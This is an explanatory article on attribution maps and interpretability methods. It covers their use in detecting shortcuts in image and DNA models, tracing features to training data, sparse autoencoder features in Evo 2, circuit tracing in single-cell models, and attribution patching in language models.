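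The test is small, with only 50 scrambled sequences, and a likelihood measures how typical a sequence is under the model. These models weren't trained to predict promoter activity, so a network trained for that task might do better. The evidence that larger models are more biased is also weak, because the models compared differ in design and training data as well as size. But the results show how a correct map could mislead. If a map highlighted the UP element in one of these models, a biologist would recognise a real regulatory element and might conclude that the model had learned where it belongs.

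*DART-Eval* (2024) uses a similar control for the motifs of human proteins. It inserts each motif, and then a shuffled copy of it, into the middle of the same 100 neutral background sequences and compares the likelihoods that the models assign to the results. The models had learned only some of the motifs, mostly those common in the genome. They were nearly always better at recognising whole regulatory elements, which contain several binding sites, so a model can recognise an element without having learned all of its motifs. High accuracy on regulatory DNA is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned any particular motif.

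### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For example, one network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of X-ray scanner. Attribution maps have exposed some shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of background snow to recognise wolves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps still help when the user doesn't know which shortcut to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*).

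They planted shortcuts in three sets of images: X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, the task was to estimate bone age, and they added a hospital tag to the images of the youngest group. Other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to clean images and checked whether the prediction changed to the associated class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

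They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The table shows the results for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, network relies on the tag: map against the tag's true location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
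| Tagged image, normal network: map against the tag's true location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: one network's map against the other's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not rely on it. In the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the tag's location slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, and running the network with and without the tag is a better test. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

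The bottom row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps of untagged images don't reveal the shortcut, but by their rule of thumb, the maps from three of the methods differed a good deal between the two networks. In practice, this difference is hard to use because a user usually has no normal version of the network to compare with, and maps can differ between training runs for harmless reasons.

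They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell below 3 only among participants who had been warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which tests for concepts the user names in advance.

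The study provides only limited evidence about DNA models because it used only images and tested neither DeepLIFT nor ISM. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective.

Newer tests mostly look for shortcuts across a whole data set:

- *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the order in which two networks rank regions of an image. If a diagnostic network relies on a patient's sex, for example, its ranking should resemble that of a network trained to predict sex. The user doesn't have to mark the suspicious regions but does have to suspect sex.
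- *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that pooling attributions over a data set assumes that a shortcut contributes in the same place in every image. Motifs move around too, which is why TF-MoDISco aligns high-scoring stretches before averaging them.
- *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by looking at examples where a cue and the correct answer disagree. Suppose that "masterpiece" usually appears in positive film reviews. If a classifier calls 30% of the negative reviews containing the word positive, but only 5% of those without it, it probably relies on the word.

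The *UNMASK* screen doesn't require an attribution map. A researcher could use it to test the suspicion that a network predicts SP1 binding from GC content, by collecting GC-rich sequences that SP1 doesn't bind and counting how often the network predicts binding.

### Tracing a feature to the training data

Finding a shortcut doesn't explain why the network learned it, though in the case of *ChromBPNet*, researchers did find the reason. Before building the final network, they trained a simpler one to predict how accessible human DNA is to proteins. The training data came from ATAC-seq, an experiment in which an enzyme called Tn5 cuts DNA wherever it can reach. DeepLIFT scores for the total number of cuts highlighted familiar motifs such as CTCF's. Scores for the distribution of cuts along the sequence also highlighted letters that matched no known protein's motif.

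TF-MoDISco grouped these letters into motifs, and the most common motifs resembled the sequences that Tn5 prefers to cut. The network predicted the experiment's results correctly, but part of what it had learned was about the enzyme rather than the cell. To check this, the developers trained a separate network on DNA outside the accessible regions, where few proteins bind. Its scores highlighted many of the same odd letters, while a CTCF motif in the same sequence made no detectable contribution.

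The maps provided the clue, but to identify the cause, researchers also had to know how ATAC-seq works and train another network. Once researchers know about a shortcut, attribution is a convenient way to check for it. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, the researchers used DeepLIFT to confirm that their network for Tn5's preferences had learned Tn5 motifs and no transcription factor motifs. They then used that network to train 1,015 ChromBPNet models.

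Other methods search the training data directly. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. In their opening example, a linear model has to learn y = x1 + x2, but x2 is zero in every training example except one, which is (0, 2). With a moderate penalty on large weights, the model predicts 2.4 for the input (0, 3), where the true answer is 3. An ordinary attribution gives all 2.4 to x2. Their method also traces the prediction to the second feature of that one training example.

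For a deep network, Bacha and George estimate how a small weight change that reduces the error on one training image would affect the error on a test image. They compute the gradient of this estimate with respect to the training image's pixels. In one training image containing a person and a dog, the method highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. They report that the method also exposed shortcuts, based on small patches, that ordinary attribution had missed.

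This comes closer to answering "why", but it describes the finished network's response to a tiny update, which may differ from what happened during training. The pixel scores are also gradients, so they have the weaknesses of any gradient map. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates which stages of training led a model to rely on a confounding feature, such as gender in a task about hair colour. Retraining without the stages that had the strongest estimated effect made the model less likely to predict the confounding feature.

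The training data don't always fully explain why a model decides as it does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that equally accurate models can work differently inside. If a network relies on motif A when motif B would have predicted binding equally well, the reason may be only its random starting weights.

### Scores for units inside the network

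We can look for the intermediate steps by attributing the output to units inside the network, and those units' activities to the inputs. For EITHER at (1, 1), DeepLIFT would show that each site contributes −0.5 to the hidden unit, whose activity falls from 1 to 0, and that this fall contributes +1 to the output. For BOTH, each site contributes +0.5 to a hidden unit whose activity rises from 0 to 1. The two networks have the same input scores, but the internal scores show that EITHER switches a unit off while BOTH switches one on.

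An attribution graph applies this idea to a language model. In the graph for one prompt, the important internal features are points and each link between them has a score, so a reader can follow a path from the words of the prompt to the output.

Such graphs can still be identical for different computations. The network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x1 + x2)/2) gives the same outputs as HALF EACH for all four combinations of sites, so one site alone gives half the output, whereas in EITHER it gives the full output. Yet this network and EITHER have the same graph at (1, 1). In both, the hidden unit falls from 1 to 0, each site contributes −0.5 to that change, and the change contributes +1 to the output. Telling them apart takes another input or a look at the weights.

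Real networks are also hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activities as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked with the model's developers, reports in *Interpreting Evo 2* that it found autoencoder features for the boundaries between exons and introns, and for larger patterns such as aspects of protein structure. The model was not given labels for any of these during training. An attribution map of one sequence could highlight the letters at an exon-intron boundary, but it couldn't show that the network represents such boundaries as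 a category.

But the name given to a feature may be only roughly right. One Evo 2 feature appeared to mark prophages, viruses whose DNA sits inside a bacterial genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, found that the feature was active in the right regions of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. As a detector, the feature scored 0.636 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. Nagai and colleagues warn that single autoencoder features often capture only part of a concept or a mixture of several. Madsen and colleagues note that autoencoders trained with different random seeds find different features.

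Knowing which features exist also doesn't show how they affect one another. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, examined this in Geneformer and scGPT, two models that take the activity of genes in a single cell as input. The procedure resembles ISM, but it changes internal features instead of letters:

1. Run the model on a cell and record the autoencoder features in every layer studied.
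2. Set one feature to zero, run the rest of the model, and record how every later feature changes.
3. Repeat for 200 cells, and keep a link between two features if the effect is large and has the same sign in more than 70% of the cells.

This produced 96,892 links across four combinations of model and data. For most links, removing the earlier feature weakened the later one. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that features mainly carry necessary rather than redundant information. But like ISM, the method misses redundancy, so no link appears if either of two features is enough to activate a third. In its largest analysis, the study also removed only 120 of about 83,000 features.

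The links partly agreed with known biology. Between 51% and 69% of them joined features with a shared biological label, but Kendiukhov had chosen the starting features partly for their good labels. With randomly chosen features, the figure was 22% to 26%, still more than twice the rate expected by chance. A harder test compared the links with experiments that turn down one gene at a time and measure the effect on others. In two cell lines, the links predicted the direction of the effects only 0.03 and 0.35 percentage points better than a baseline that accounted for how often increases and decreases occurred. They didn't predict the size of the effects at all. Kendiukhov therefore separates causes within the model from causes within the cell, and the same distinction applies to attribution maps.

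Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a model's internal activity, can also reveal different computations behind similar behaviour. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained language models to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a washing machine's noise or price mattered. They compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one could accurately state the preferences behind its choices.

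Atkinson and colleagues scored each model's components on both tasks, choosing products and stating preferences, and compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for models that stated their preferences accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. In the accurate models, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the others, stating preferences depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. Testing only the choices would have missed this difference, which mattered when the models faced another task.

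All the accurate models were built on a later training checkpoint than the inaccurate ones, so the checkpoint itself may explain some of the difference in similarity. The scores show where the important components are, but not what they compute. Like any attribution, they need a reference, which here was the model with its newly trained components turned off. Applying attribution inside a network gives more detail about the steps, but the choice of reference, redundancy and gradient errors are still problems.

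### When a what-if answer is enough

People often don't need to know how or why a model decides. A doctor who finds a rare variant in a patient may only want to know whether the model predicts less binding with a C than with a T. ISM gives the exact difference between those two predictions. "The prediction is lower because of the C" is a partial explanation, since it identifies a difference that changes the outcome. It is correct whether the network counts sites or checks them one by one.

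The same kind of answer would be enough to reject the network that relied on a hospital tag. If removing the tag changes the estimated age of the bones, the hospital shouldn't use the network, whatever its internal steps are. The difficulty in that case was thinking of the tag as a possible influence.

Methods that examine a model's internals aren't yet better for such purposes. The largest of Kendiukhov's four graphs has 52,116 links, too many to read, and its predictions about real cells were nearly useless. ISM and DeepLIFT have guided successful edits to DNA, though only in a few regions. Nagai and colleagues describe attribution as a way to generate hypotheses, which experiments on the model and then on cells can test.

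Even designers of interpretable models still measure how the output changes when the input changes. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which designed the language model Steerling-8B to be interpretable. One of their requirements is a score for each input word, defined as the change in the output's logit when a mask replaces the word. Masked words appeared throughout the model's training, whereas a row of Ns may be unlike a DNA network's training data. The model also divides each logit into contributions from named concepts plus a remainder. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

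Madsen and colleagues don't claim that this makes the whole model understandable. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so its score could be correct even if the label is incomplete. The model can retrieve training examples that it represents as similar to an output, but they say this doesn't show which examples caused the output.

Knowing how a prediction changes when the sequence changes is not enough to repair a model. ISM could have correctly shown the developers of *ChromBPNet* that changing certain letters altered the predicted pattern of cuts. But they knew the effect came from the experiment only after they traced it to the enzyme Tn5. They then used a separate network to model the enzyme's preferences and trained the main network to explain the rest of the pattern.
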